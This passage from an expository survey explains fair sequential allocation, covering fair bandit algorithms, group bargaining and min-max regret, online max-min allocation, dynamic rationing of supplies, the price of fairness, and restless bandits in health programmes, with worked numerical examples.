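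Sarkar and colleagues removed this condition in their 2025 paper. Their method, Welfarist-UCB, goes through all the arms in a random order, then again in a new random order, and so on. It switches to UCB when some arm has a clearly positive mean and enough trials. If the noise in the rewards is no worse than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, regret for a fixed q is at most of order

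σ · k^((q+1)/2) / √T,

ignoring logarithms. The best lower bound at the time was σ√(k/T), so it was unclear how much of the gap was unavoidable and how much came from trying all the arms equally often.

### How much early people must lose

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, settled the question in July 2026, up to logarithmic factors. They proved that no method can guarantee regret below order

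σ√(k^max(1,q) / T).

For q up to 1 this is the ordinary rate, which applies because a power mean with p below 1 never exceeds the ordinary average. For higher q, the proof uses an argument about information:

1. Consider k possible cases. In each, a different arm has mean μ and all the others have mean 0, with normally distributed noise.
2. Let s be the chance that the planner picks the good arm in a given round, averaged over the cases. The person in that round then expects sμ on average. Without any evidence, s is 1/k.
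3. A reward differs from pure noise only if the planner picked the good arm. The average information gained in a round is therefore at most s · μ²/(2σ²).
4. Raising s to a few times 1/k takes information of order 1/k. Since s is still about 1/k during this time, the planner needs on the order of σ²/μ² rounds.
5. The power mean depends on the sum of (μ/m_t)^q, to which a person with the best arm adds 1. Each person in these early rounds adds about k^q, so together they add about k^q σ²/μ².
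6. If μ = σ√(k^q/T), this early total is of order T, comparable to what the entire run would add if everyone had the best arm. The planner then loses a fixed fraction of μ, which gives the lower bound.

The planner rarely picks the good arm at first, so early people do badly and learning is slow. Trying every arm equally often prolongs this period. If the planner needs N trials of the good arm to recognise it, equal exploration takes about kN rounds, and everyone in those rounds expects only μ/k. Step 4 does not rule out improving after about N rounds.

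### UCB-HARE

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury's method, UCB-HARE, achieves this by concentrating early trials on a few arms. The last four letters stand for Harmonic Anchored Rank Exploration. It works as follows:

1. Rank the arms in a random order.
2. Divide the run into pairs of rounds. Use one round of each pair to explore and the other to play safe, and toss a coin to decide which comes first.
3. To choose what to explore, count 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for each number list the ranks that divide it. The schedule begins 1; 1, 2; 1, 3; 1, 2, 4. Rank 1 appears twice as often as rank 2 and ten times as often as rank 10.
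4. To play safe, calculate a low estimate for every arm (its average so far minus a margin). If the highest of these is above zero, use that arm, which is called the anchor. If none is above zero, repeat the arm being explored.
5. Once there is an anchor and every arm has had enough trials, switch to UCB for the rest of the run. The required number of trials is 32σ²L/B², where B is the anchor's low estimate and L is a logarithmic term.

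Once the first r arms in the ranking have had about N trials each, the chance that the planner has found the good arm is r/k. Every later person then has an expected reward of order rμ*/k, because the coin toss gives them an even chance of getting the anchor. The planner does not need to know N, which depends on μ*, because under this schedule the first r arms reach N trials each after a number of rounds roughly proportional to rN, whatever N is.

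With 100 arms and q = 3, the sum that determines regret is about 100 million × N under equal exploration. If the chance of having found the good arm rises by 1/100 every N rounds, the sum is about 1.2 million × N. The harmonic schedule multiplies this smaller sum by a logarithmic factor, and UCB-HARE's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The next table ignores constants and logarithms and sets k = 100, q = 3 and σ = 1:

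| Method | Bound on regret for q above 1 | Rounds needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-UCB | √k / T^(1/(4q)) | 10²⁴ |
| Welfarist-UCB | σk^((q+1)/2) / √T | 10 billion |
| UCB-HARE | σk^(q/2) / √T | 100 million |

At q = 1, UCB-HARE would need only 10,000 rounds, so moving from q = 1 to q = 3 takes 10,000 times as many people for the same regret. The lower bound shows that no method can avoid this increase. The actual numbers of rounds would be larger, since one step of the proof alone has a constant of 34 × 4^q, about 2,200 at q = 3. Few clinical trials with 100 treatments could use q = 3, but with two treatments the same change in q multiplies the number of rounds by only 4.

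In simulations with 50 arms and a million rounds, UCB-HARE's regret fell faster than that of the two earlier methods. Another simulation had 200 arms, five with means from 200 to 1,000 and the rest with means of 10. People's expected reward stayed at about 25 throughout exploration under Welfarist-UCB, but rose in steps under UCB-HARE as the planner found better anchors. At q = 10 and q = 20, regret levelled off under both methods because the score depended mainly on the worst round. None of the arms was worthless, so the simulations leave out the hardest cases.

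UCB-HARE protects early people only in expectation, and it always gives the first four the same arm, so they tend to do well or badly together. If only one of 100 arms is any good, there is a 99 per cent chance that all four get nothing. Welfarist-UCB gives them four different arms. Each person still has a 1 per cent chance of getting the good arm, but at most one of them can get it. The power mean rates the two procedures equally for these four people because it uses only each person's expected reward.

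### Groups that can learn from each other

A planner can spread the losses from experiments across groups that keep returning, such as age groups or the patients of different clinics, but it cannot compensate a patient who never returns. When each group learns only from its own results, rarely served groups lose the most per member, because total regret under a method like UCB grows with the logarithm of the number of people served. Suppose a group of 10,000 and a group of a million face equally hard problems. The smaller group's total loss is about two-thirds of the larger group's, so its loss per member is about 67 times as high. Sharing results between groups can reduce this loss, but some people must still try the poor arms.

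Suppose two clinics can both prescribe a shared drug that works for 30 per cent of patients. The north clinic also has its own drug, which works for 40 per cent, and the south clinic has one that works for 50 per cent. Neither clinic knows these rates. The north clinic needs 400 trials of the shared drug to be confident that its own is better, and the south clinic, where the difference is twice as large, needs 100. Each trial means 0.1 fewer expected recoveries at the north clinic and 0.2 fewer at the south, so if each clinic experimented alone, the north would lose 40 expected recoveries and the south 20.

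If the clinics share results, 400 trials are enough for both. The total loss is smallest, at 40, when the north clinic runs them all. The south clinic then avoids its entire loss of 20, while the north clinic's loss is not reduced at all, even though it has the worse drugs.

Baek and Farias, in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that when groups have access to overlapping sets of arms, the group whose best arm is worst gains nothing from sharing information under any policy that minimises total regret in long runs, if there is a single such group. Poor arms are closest in value to that group's best arm, so the group loses least from each trial and also needs the most trials to rule them out.

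Their alternative comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. A group's saving is the loss it would have had alone minus its actual loss, and the planner maximises the product of the groups' savings. For the clinics, the south should run 50 trials and the north 350, which saves the south 10 and the north 5. Their algorithm, PF-UCB, estimates the right shares of testing as it learns. When a member of a group arrives, the planner picks an arm that needs testing and that the group has tested less than its share. If there is none, it picks the arm that looks best for that group.

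Baek and Farias applied the idea to data on 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. The planner chose among three dose levels, using five facts about each patient. They calculated the following long-run losses, as multiples of ln T, for three racial groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
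| Lowest total loss | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Bargaining solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Groups B and C would lose similar amounts if each were on its own. The policy with the lowest total loss saves B 69.2 but C only 7.6. Bargaining raises C's saving to 24.6 and increases the total loss by only 1 per cent. These figures come from solving an optimisation problem rather than from a trial, and Baek and Farias have not proved that their algorithm for this more complex setting achieves them.

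### Minimising the largest group's loss

Bargaining still leaves group C with a loss of 54 and group A with none. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead minimise the largest loss of any group. In their model, every group picks an arm in every round and sees everyone's results. They take the largest group loss in each possible run before averaging over runs, so large losses count even if they fall on different groups in different runs.

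Their algorithm, Col-UCB, keeps a list of arms that might still be the best for some group. In each round, a linear programme sets the probability that each group tests each arm on the list. It makes the least-tested arm's share of testing as large as possible, while limiting every group's estimated loss in that round to about the current margin of uncertainty. A group that is not testing picks the arm that looks best for it. The largest loss of any group is within a factor of order (ln T)² of the lowest that any method can guarantee.

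How much sharing helps depends on who can do the testing. If all groups can use all the arms, the worst-case loss per group is of order √(kT/G), where G is the number of groups, so four groups lose half as much each as one group alone. It is much harder to help a group when the others already have far better arms, because every test costs them a lot. Suppose N such groups help test an arm:

1. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² tests, so each helper loses about 1/(ε²N).
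2. If the difference is too small to detect, the group that needs help loses up to εT.
3. The two losses are equal when ε = (NT)^(−1/3), and each is then T^(2/3) / N^(1/3).

A group learning alone over T rounds loses about √T, so these helpers reduce the loss only if there are more than √T of them. Over a million rounds, the first 1,000 helpers do not reduce the worst-case loss, and halving it takes 8,000.

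### Equal losses or the highest minimum reward

Minimising the largest regret sounds like maximin, but regret measures how far a group falls short of its own best arm, not how well off it is. The difference matters for the two clinics. If each treats 10,000 patients, the four objectives give these results:

| Objective | Trials, north / south | Loss, north / south | Recoveries, north / south |
|---|---|---|---|
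| Lowest total loss | 400 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 3,960 / 5,000 |
| Bargaining | 350 / 50 | 35 / 10 | 3,965 / 4,990 |
| Smallest largest loss | 267 / 133 | 26.7 / 26.7 | 3,973 / 4,973 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0 / 400 | 0 / 80 | 4,000 / 4,920 |

When maximin is applied to rewards, the south clinic runs every trial, because its patients do better whatever happens. If regret is equalised instead, the north clinic runs two-thirds of the trials.

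The argument for equalising regret is that the planner decides who experiments, not which drugs each clinic has. Regret measures only the loss from experimenting, so equal regret is a natural way to divide that burden. Maximising the lowest reward could require almost unlimited sacrifices from the south clinic, because it would still be ahead after losing 900 recoveries to spare the north clinic the loss of one.

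One argument for comparing rewards rather than regret is that patients care whether they recover, not how close their clinic came to the best it could have done. A clinic whose only drug works for one patient in ten has zero regret, because it has no choice to get wrong, so it counts as the best off when clinics are compared by regret. Equal regret can also be unfair even if regret is the right measure, since the south clinic loses 26.7 here but would lose only 20 if it refused to cooperate. Bargaining avoids this by counting only how much cooperation reduces each clinic's loss compared with learning alone.

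The better objective depends on what the planner controls. Regret is a better objective for a research network that only coordinates trials, preferably with a guarantee that no group loses more than it would alone. A health service that also decides which clinics get the better drugs is partly responsible for the gap in recoveries, so it has a stronger reason to maximise the lowest reward.

For groups of different sizes, either measure should be calculated per person. If the north clinic treats 1,000 patients and the south 19,000, equal total losses of 26.7 mean that each northern patient loses, on average, 19 times as much as each southern patient. Equalising the loss per patient means that the north clinic runs about 38 of the 400 trials. Blanchard and Goyal's model avoids the problem because it serves every group equally often, but a planner who applies their objective to the total losses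 of real groups, which differ in size, would burden members of the smallest groups most.

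## Allocating when future supply or demand is unknown

A planner who can see what each item is worth to every user doesn't need to experiment, but may still not know what will arrive next. A food bank with a pallet of yoghurt can ask which charities want it, but has to send it out before tomorrow's donations come in. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in Dynamic Fair Allocation* (2022) distinguishes two versions of the problem. With online supply, items arrive one at a time for a fixed group of users. With online demand, the planner starts with a fixed stock and users arrive one at a time. In both cases, we assume the planner cannot reverse an allocation.

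### Items in the worst possible order

*Online Algorithms for the Santa Claus Problem* (Hajiaghayi, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three users. The first item is worth 1 to each of them, but later items are worth nothing to one of them. Everyone can get something only if that user gets the first item. The planner can't tell the users apart when the first item arrives, so picking at random is right one time in three. If the planner always picks the same user, an opponent who controls the later items can ensure that the choice is wrong.

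Having more items does not help. Suppose there are ten users, and the first 1,000 items are worth 1 to everybody. Another 9,000 items follow, 1,000 for each of nine users, each worth 1 to that user and nothing to anyone else. With hindsight, the planner would give all the shared items to the tenth user, and everybody would have 1,000. But the planner cannot tell who the tenth user is until the shared items are gone. At least one user expects no more than 100 of them, and the opponent can choose that user to be the one who gets nothing from the later items. The competitive ratio, which is the share of the best hindsight result that a rule is guaranteed to reach, is therefore at most 1/10, or 1/n for n users.

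Kawase and Sumita (2021), in *Online Max-min Fair Allocation*, show that a planner can come close to this limit in a long run by giving each item to a random user and ignoring the values. Each user then expects 1/n of what all the items together are worth to them, and even with hindsight nobody could get more than all the items. If OPT is the best hindsight minimum, the expected minimum is at least

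OPT/n − a term of order √(OPT · ln OPT).

When an opponent chooses the items, a rule that considers users' needs can guarantee less than random assignment does. With two users, random assignment guarantees about half of OPT over a long run. Kawase and Sumita prove that a rule guarantees at most 38 per cent if it assigns each item to increase a fixed score, such as the Nash product or a power mean, as much as possible. The opponent first sends many items that A values far more than B does. If the rule gives B only a few of them, the opponent then sends hardly anything else that B wants. If the rule gives B many of them, the opponent later sends plenty more that B wants, so A should have received the early items.

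The guarantees are much worse when there are few items. Suppose three users want the first item, only two of them want the second, and only one of those two wants the third. Everyone gets something only if each item goes to the user who wants no later item. The planner has a 1/3 chance of choosing that user for the first item and a 1/2 chance for the second, so the probability that everyone gets something is 1/6. With n users it is 1/n!, or about one in 3.6 million for ten users. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2017), in *Most Competitive Mechanisms in Online Fair Division*, instead use the minimum of the users' expected rewards. Drawing lots among the users who want each item scores 1/3 on this measure in the three-user example, because the worst-off user wants only the first item and has a 1/3 chance of getting it.

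### What random arrival restores

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also let the opponent choose the items but not their order, which is random. In the example with ten users, the first 100 arrivals include about ten shared items and about ten items for each of the nine users who have their own. This is almost always enough to show that the tenth user has none. If the planner has divided the shared items equally until then, the tenth user has missed about nine of them and can receive all the rest, or about 990 out of 1,000 in total.

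Hajiaghayi and colleagues do not need to identify such users explicitly. Their rule assigns each item so as to raise a smoothed version of the minimum as much as possible:

−(1/ε) · ln(e^(−εu₁) + … + e^(−εuₙ)),

where the u's are the users' running totals. This score is never more than (ln n)/ε below the true minimum. Halfway through, the rule resets the running totals to zero. The proof needs this because the items still to come depend on which ones have already arrived, and the reset limits how much that dependence can affect the choices. The rule may split an item between users, but if items are indivisible, the planner can treat the shares as probabilities and draw lots.

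When each item is worth at most 1, the rule guarantees (1 − ε) · OPT minus a term of order (ln n)/ε. If OPT is below a constant times (ln n)/ε, no rule can guarantee a fraction 1 − ε of it. With only a few items of each kind, one user's own items may all arrive late, and until then the planner cannot tell that user from the user who has none.

Kawase and Sumita make the stronger assumption that each item's values are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Like Harada and colleagues' rental algorithm, their rule gives each item to the user with the highest discounted value, but it uses actual values rather than estimates. The discount factor is (1 − ε)^u, where u is the user's running total. Kawase and Sumita adapted the idea from Devanur and colleagues' work on resource allocation, which required a known number of items and a limited number of item types.

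Their paper opens with an example in which Alice and Bob share snacks. Alice values the first six at 0.7, 1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and Bob values them at 0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. With ε set to ½ for illustration, the discounted rule compares with the alternatives as follows:

| Rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever values the snack more | 4.9 | 0 |
| Taking turns, Alice first | 2.2 | 0.3 |
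| Discounted values | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Best minimum with hindsight | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Taking turns gives Bob three snacks he hardly wants, while the discounted rule gives him only the two he values most.

If the run is long enough that the expected value of OPT is at least (2/ε²) · ln(n/ε), the expected minimum under this rule is at least 1 − 2ε times that value. With ten users, guaranteeing 90 per cent requires an expected OPT of about 4,200. A planner who knows the number of items m in advance can choose ε so that regret is at most of order √(m ln m).

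The smoothed minimum and the discount give users similar weights, because a small gain for a user with total u raises the smoothed minimum in proportion to e^(−εu). Both rules work because, under random arrivals, a user who has received little so far is probably hard to serve and will remain so. This inference fails in the worst-case order, where all ten users have about the same total when the shared items run out. Their weights are therefore about equal, even though one of them will get nothing more.

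### Power means and last week's records

Regret per round can fall faster when the objective is a power mean instead of the minimum. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) covers power means with any finite exponent p below 1. If all items come from the same unknown distribution, a simple rule works well: give each item to the user whose gain raises the power mean most. After T rounds, its regret per round is of order 1/T, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/√T for Kawase and Sumita's maximin rule.

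They also let the distribution change from round to round, as when a food bank receives bread in the morning and fresh vegetables in the evening. Without further information, no rule can make regret per round approach zero. But one earlier run, such as last week's records, is enough to restore the 1/T rate if this week's item in each round comes from the same distribution as last week's. The method works as follows:

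1. When an item arrives, assume that the remaining items will be the ones that arrived at the same times last week.
2. Find the allocation of the current item and these predicted items that gives the highest power mean, counting what users already have.
3. Assign the current item as that allocation requires, then repeat the calculation when the next item arrives.

If conditions have changed since last week, the bound on regret per round becomes 1/√T plus a measure of the average change.

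Yang and colleagues leave out maximin and refer to Kawase and Sumita's specialised methods for it. Yang and colleagues' greedy rule would work poorly for maximin. Once everybody has something, giving an item to any user who values it raises the power mean, so the rule can balance how much each user wants the item against how little they have. Under maximin, an item raises the score only if it goes to the worst-off user. A greedy planner would therefore give that user the next item even if they barely wanted it, which is how the simpler rule in the coat and watch example fell about a tenth short of the best minimum.

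A planner can still get close to maximin by maximising a power mean with a very negative exponent p. With ten users and p = −20, the resulting allocation gives the worst-off user at least 89 per cent of the best possible minimum.

### Why regret and competitive ratio disagree

A rule can have regret that becomes negligible per round in one analysis and a competitive ratio of only 1/n in another, mostly because the analyses assume different things about arrivals. If items arrive at random, a shortfall of order √(m ln m) becomes a tiny fraction of the total as m grows, so the ratio approaches 1. In the worst case, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (2020) points out that the growth rate of regret is then not very informative, and uses the competitive ratio instead.

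The measures can also give different results for the same arrivals. In one of Kawase and Sumita's examples, there are 100 items and 100 users, grouped into 50 pairs. Each item is worth 1 either to one user or to both members of a pair, and the planner knows the probabilities. If a pair's first item is worth 1 to both members and the next to only one, there is an even chance that the planner gave the first item to the wrong person. This can happen in any of the 50 pairs, so even when everyone could have had an item with hindsight, no planner can achieve this more than about once in 2,200 times.

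The competitive ratio here is close to zero, but regret is never more than 1 because even the best allocation gives the worst-off user only one item. Regret is more informative if that item is one meal out of a year's meals, but the ratio is more informative if it is a kidney, since a regret of 1 then means that somebody who could have had a kidney goes without.

### The maximin share

Work on online allocation also uses a guarantee with a similar name, the maximin share. A user's maximin share is the most value they can guarantee themselves if they divide all the items into n bundles and receive the bundle they value least. It depends only on the user's own valuation and on n, so nobody has to compare one user's reward with another's.

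Suppose A values each of four identical items at 10 and B values each at 2. A's maximin share is 20 and B's is 4, so giving each of them two items provides exactly those shares. Maximin welfare is highest when A gets one item and B gets three, for rewards of 10 and 6. A's reward is then half the maximin share of 20.

Berlin, Eden and Feldman (2026), in *Online Maximin-Share Allocation with MMS Advice*, proved that when items arrive one by one, even a planner who knows every user's share in advance cannot guarantee everyone more than a fraction 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) of their share, where n is the number of users. This fraction is roughly 1/ln n, and for 100 users the limit is 19 per cent. Their algorithm approaches this limit as n grows. They also report an earlier finding that a planner without such knowledge cannot guarantee any positive fraction, even with three users and at most six items.

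Large items cause much of this difficulty. A user's maximin share cannot exceed 1/n of their value for all the items, and random assignment gives each user about that much over a long sequence of small items. In the example with 1,000 shared items, the tenth user would divide them into ten bundles of 100, so their maximin share is 100. They can expect to receive all of it, even though this is only a tenth of the best hindsight minimum. A planner can therefore give everyone their maximin share and still perform very badly on the maximin objective.

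### Rationing a fixed stock

When demand is uncertain, the planner knows the stock but not how much later users will need. *Sequential Resource Allocation for Nonprofit Operations* (Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz, 2014) takes the problem from food distribution, where a truck visits several agencies and its crew learn what each one needs only when they arrive. An agency's reward is its fill rate, the amount it receives divided by the amount it needs. The planner maximises the expected value of the lowest fill rate. An agency that needs nothing is given a fill rate of 1.

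Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, allow needs to be correlated, as they were when COVID-19 spread between American states in 2020 and the federal government had to ration medical equipment. Their policy divides the remaining stock in proportion to need, using expected need for the sites still to come. If s is the remaining stock, d the current site's need and f the expected total need of later sites given everything observed so far, the current site gets

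s · d/(d + f), or d if that is less.

Suppose a truck has 100 crates and site A needs all of them. Site B is equally likely to need 100 crates or none, so its expected need is 50. The policy gives A 100 × 100/150, or about 67 crates, and keeps 33 for B. The table compares this with two other choices:

| Crates for A | A's fill rate | B's fill rate if it needs 100 | Expected minimum | Minimum of expectations |
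|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The expected minimum is the same for all three choices because an extra crate for A raises the minimum if B needs nothing and lowers it by the same amount if B needs 100. The minimum of expectations is highest under the proportional policy, which gives each site an expected fill rate of two-thirds. But if B needs nothing, 33 crates come back on the truck even though A is short.

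Manshadi and colleagues measure policies against the fill rate everybody would get if total need were certain to equal its expected value. In this example, that benchmark is 100/150, or two-thirds, so an expected minimum fill rate of one half is three-quarters of it. They prove that no policy can guarantee a higher fraction for two sites with this ratio of expected need to stock, and that the proportional policy always achieves the best possible guarantee. The guarantee falls as the number of sites grows, but never below one half. If the objective is instead the minimum of the sites' expected fill rates, the guarantee is at least three-quarters for any number of sites, and the proportional policy again achieves the best possible guarantee.

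Hindsight is too demanding to use as the benchmark. Suppose a truck may visit up to 100 sites, each needing the whole load, and the number of sites that need anything is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. A planner who knew the number would divide the load equally, for an average fill rate of 5.2 per cent. A planner who has to decide at each stop without knowing it can achieve an average minimum fill rate of at most 1 per cent. The ratio between these results grows without limit, roughly as ln n, where n is the maximum number of sites, so no policy can guarantee a fixed fraction of the hindsight result for every n.

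A simpler policy is to give every site the same fixed fraction of its need until the stock runs out. It is easy to explain, and the federal government's initial formula for medical supplies worked this way. But the policy cannot adjust to what early needs reveal about later ones, and even with the best fraction, its guarantee can be as low as 41 per cent of the benchmark. Its guarantee is stronger than the proportional policy's only when total need is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation below about 30 per cent of the mean.

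Manshadi and colleagues compared the policies in 1,000 simulated epidemics in four neighbouring towns, using parameters from COVID-19 research and a stock equal to the average total need. The lowest fill rate averaged 0.78 under the proportional policy, 0.54 under the best fixed fraction and 0.83 with hindsight. An optimisation that used the full probability distribution reached only 0.785, so knowing more than the expected needs added almost nothing. When the planner's forecasts were about 25 per cent too high, the proportional policy still averaged 0.78, while the fixed fraction fell to 0.47.

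Food Bank News describes a test closer to real operations, which used data from the Food Bank of the Southern Tier in New York State. Researchers modelled a 212-mile truck route through one county and applied a computer-learned allocation rule. The rule filled about 78 per cent of orders, with a Gini coefficient of 0.19, where 0 means perfect equality. The article calls this "near-perfect", but neither number measures how the worst-off site did. If the Gini coefficient refers to fill rates, both numbers would be about the same with a third of the sites receiving only a third of their orders and the rest receiving everything.

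## How much total reward is given up

A planner who sends the helper to user B in five rounds out of six collects 3.33 per round, although always helping user A would bring in 10. The price of fairness expresses this loss as a fraction:

price of fairness = (maximum total − total under the fair allocation) / maximum total.

For A and B, maximin gives up two-thirds of the total reward and Nash welfare gives up 40 per cent. In the television example with ten users, maximin gave up only 9 per cent. When every user values the arms the same way, maximin gives up nothing, because the planner can rotate the best arms.

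Both totals in the formula assume a planner who already knows the values, so the price of fairness leaves out the reward lost to learning. It also leaves out how much the worst-off user gains. Under maximin, B gains 1.67 per round and A loses 8.33, five times as much.

### How large the loss can be

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), worked out worst-case limits on this loss. They assume that the planner can mix allocations, for instance by alternating between them over many rounds. Their simplest bounds also assume that every user has the same best possible reward. With n users, the loss is then at most

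- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under maximin,
- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under Nash welfare.

| Users | Largest loss, maximin | Largest loss, Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 25 | 85% | 64% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

The Nash formula gives the exact maximum loss of total reward only when the number of users, n, is a square number. For two users it gives 8.6 per cent, but *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that the true maximum is 6.7 per cent.

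Two arms are enough to reach the maximin limit for two users. Suppose the first arm gives user A a reward of 1 and user B ½, and the second gives A 0 and B 1. Always choosing the first arm yields a total reward of 1.5 per round. The maximin policy chooses it in two rounds out of three, which gives each user an average of ⅔ per round. The total is then 1.33, one-ninth less than 1.5.

Losses are larger when many users can do well at the same time and others can do well only at their expense. Suppose a computer network has 50 links, each able to carry one unit of traffic. Fifty short connections use one link each, and 49 long connections each cross all 50 links. The total is highest, at 50, when every short connection has a link to itself and the long connections carry nothing. Under maximin, the 50 connections on each link share it equally, so all 99 connections carry 0.02 each, for a total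 of 1.98. The loss is 96 per cent, which is exactly the limit for 99 users. Together, the long connections gain 0.98 and the short ones lose 49.

A short argument shows that the maximin loss cannot be larger. Suppose rewards are scaled so that each user's best possible reward is 1, and let S be the maximum total reward, of which user i receives uᵢ.

1. Use the total-maximising allocation in a share z of the rounds. User i then has z·uᵢ.
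2. Bring every user up to at least z by choosing user i's favourite allocation in a further share z(1 − uᵢ) of the rounds.
3. These shares add up to z + z(n − S). Setting the sum to 1 gives z = 1/(n + 1 − S).
4. Maximin must give everyone at least this much, so its total is at least n/(n + 1 − S). As a fraction of S, that is n/[S(n + 1 − S)], which is smallest when S is (n + 1)/2. The fraction is then 4n/(n + 1)².

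The helper example breaks the 11 per cent limit for two users because A's best possible reward is five times B's. For such cases, the maximin rule in this literature compares each user's reward as a fraction of their own best possible reward. Under this rule, A and B would each get half the rounds, and the loss would be 40 per cent. The loss under this rule can never exceed 1 − 1/n for n users, because the planner can always give each user their favourite allocation in 1/n of the rounds. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the loss is largest when one user's best possible reward is much larger than everyone else's.

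Nash welfare has the same limit of 1 − 1/n, since no alternative can give a user more than n times their Nash reward. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves a similar result for a planner who uses predictions to decide which members of two equally large groups get a scarce resource. Proportional fairness, another name for the Nash criterion, selects at least half as many correct recipients as the best possible rule, minus an allowance for prediction errors.

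Maximin applied to the rewards themselves has no such limit, even with two users. If a round of help is worth a to user A and a smaller amount b to user B, the fraction of the maximum total reward lost is (a − b)/(a + b). When a is 10 and b is 0.01, the loss is 99.8 per cent. Harsanyi's counterexamples, such as the patient with terminal cancer, depend on the same kind of large difference in benefit.

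The equal-maxima assumption is reasonable when users rank the options on private scales, because the planner can rescale those freely, but not when rewards are in shared units such as years of life, money or hours of delay. In 2021, 43,617 new patients joined the American kidney waiting list and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. A planner who scores those transplants by the healthy years they add cannot assume that every patient would gain the same number.

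### Large markets with random values

The worst cases require carefully chosen values. When Glazner and Leshem (2026) drew the values at random in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, they found that the price of maximin fairness tends to zero as the market grows.

In this model, n users share m indivisible items, and each user's value for each item is drawn independently from the same distribution. The planner sees all the values and allocates the items once. A planner who maximises total value gives each item to the user who values it most, even if some users get nothing. When there are as many items as users, about 37 per cent of users get nothing.

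The threshold test used earlier to find the best minimum also explains why maximin does so well here. A minimum of τ is possible if the links between users and the items worth at least τ to them contain a perfect matching. Let p be the chance that a value reaches τ. The main obstacle is that some user or item may have no links. A given user has none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), so the expected number of such users is about n·e^(−np). This drops below 1 once p exceeds (ln n)/n. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that large random networks almost always have a perfect matching when p is just above this point and almost never have one when p is just below it.

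With 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the planner can therefore usually give everybody an item from about the top 0.8 per cent of the value distribution. The total-reward planner gets items from roughly the top 0.1 per cent. How much this difference matters depends on the distribution's upper tail:

- If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both planners get nearly 1 per item. The loss is typically below 5 per cent with 100 users and below 1 per cent with 1,000.
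- If values follow an exponential distribution, in which high values are rare but have no upper limit, the worst-off user's value guarantees only that the loss is below about 35 per cent with 1,000 users and 23 per cent with a million.
- If the chance of a value above x falls only as 1/x³, the cut-off for the top 0.1 per cent is twice the cut-off for the top 0.8 per cent, and the corresponding ratio keeps growing with the market.

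The theorem covers the first two distributions, which have light tails. Glazner and Leshem calculated the relevant cut-offs for very large markets and found that convergence can be extremely slow even for these distributions. They leave open what happens with heavy tails when the number of items grows in proportion to the number of users.

The result is easier to obtain when the number of users stays fixed and the number of items grows. The planner can then give every item to whoever values it most. By symmetry, each user wins about 1/n of the items and their totals even out, so the total-reward rule is nearly a maximin rule. This holds even for heavy-tailed values, provided their variance is finite.

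### Users who are harder to help

Both versions of the result depend on users being statistically alike. Suppose instead that A's value for each item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and B's anything from 0 to 2. The values are still independent and their tails are as light as before. Maximising the total gives A nine items in ten and yields 5.07 per item. Maximin gives A only about 15 per cent of the items, those that A values unusually highly compared with B. Each user then averages 0.97 per item, and the total is 62 per cent lower, a loss only slightly smaller than the 67 per cent with fixed values. Adding more items does not reduce this loss, because B still gains less from them on average than A does.

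Kidney exchange is a real example of this dependence on similarity. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) studies programmes in which patients swap incompatible donors, and uses a fairness criterion for groups of patients rather than maximin. In a very large pool, the criterion does not reduce total reward if the groups have the same mix of blood types, but the loss can reach the paper's upper bound if the mixes differ.

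### Restless bandits in health programmes

Health programmes with too few staff face a harder version of this problem, because patients' conditions change whether or not anyone helps them. Researchers model this as a restless bandit. Each person is in some state, such as taking their medicine or not, and the probabilities of moving between states depend on whether they get help. The planner can help only a fixed number of people per round. The people are the arms of the bandit, but they also receive the rewards, so they are the users whose expected rewards the maximin objective compares.

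Finding the best plan is computationally intractable, so planners who maximise the total use a shortcut called the Whittle index. A person's index is the hypothetical charge per use of help at which the planner would be indifferent between helping them now and leaving them alone. The planner helps the people with the highest indices. Anyone whose prospects are the same with or without help has an index of zero.

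Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated such a rule for 1,000 rounds with 100 people, ten of whom could get help in each round. Almost half never got any, while about 30 per cent got it more than 50 times. They proposed guaranteeing everyone help at least twice in every 50 rounds. Like the quotas for arms discussed at the start, this guarantees each person a share of the help rather than a result.

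*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply maximin to outcomes in this setting. Its motivating example is a diabetes programme with a limited supply of blood-sugar monitors. One group of patients is good with technology and improves quickly with a monitor. A second group needs a monitor for about twice as long, and a third improves without one. Maximising total reward favours the first group, while dividing the monitors equally wastes some on the third.

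Their maximin method compares groups by average reward per member and divides the budget as follows:

1. Estimate each group's average reward over the whole run if it gets no help.
2. Give one unit of help per round to the group with the lowest average.
3. Estimate that group's average again and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.
4. Within each group, help the people with the highest Whittle indices.

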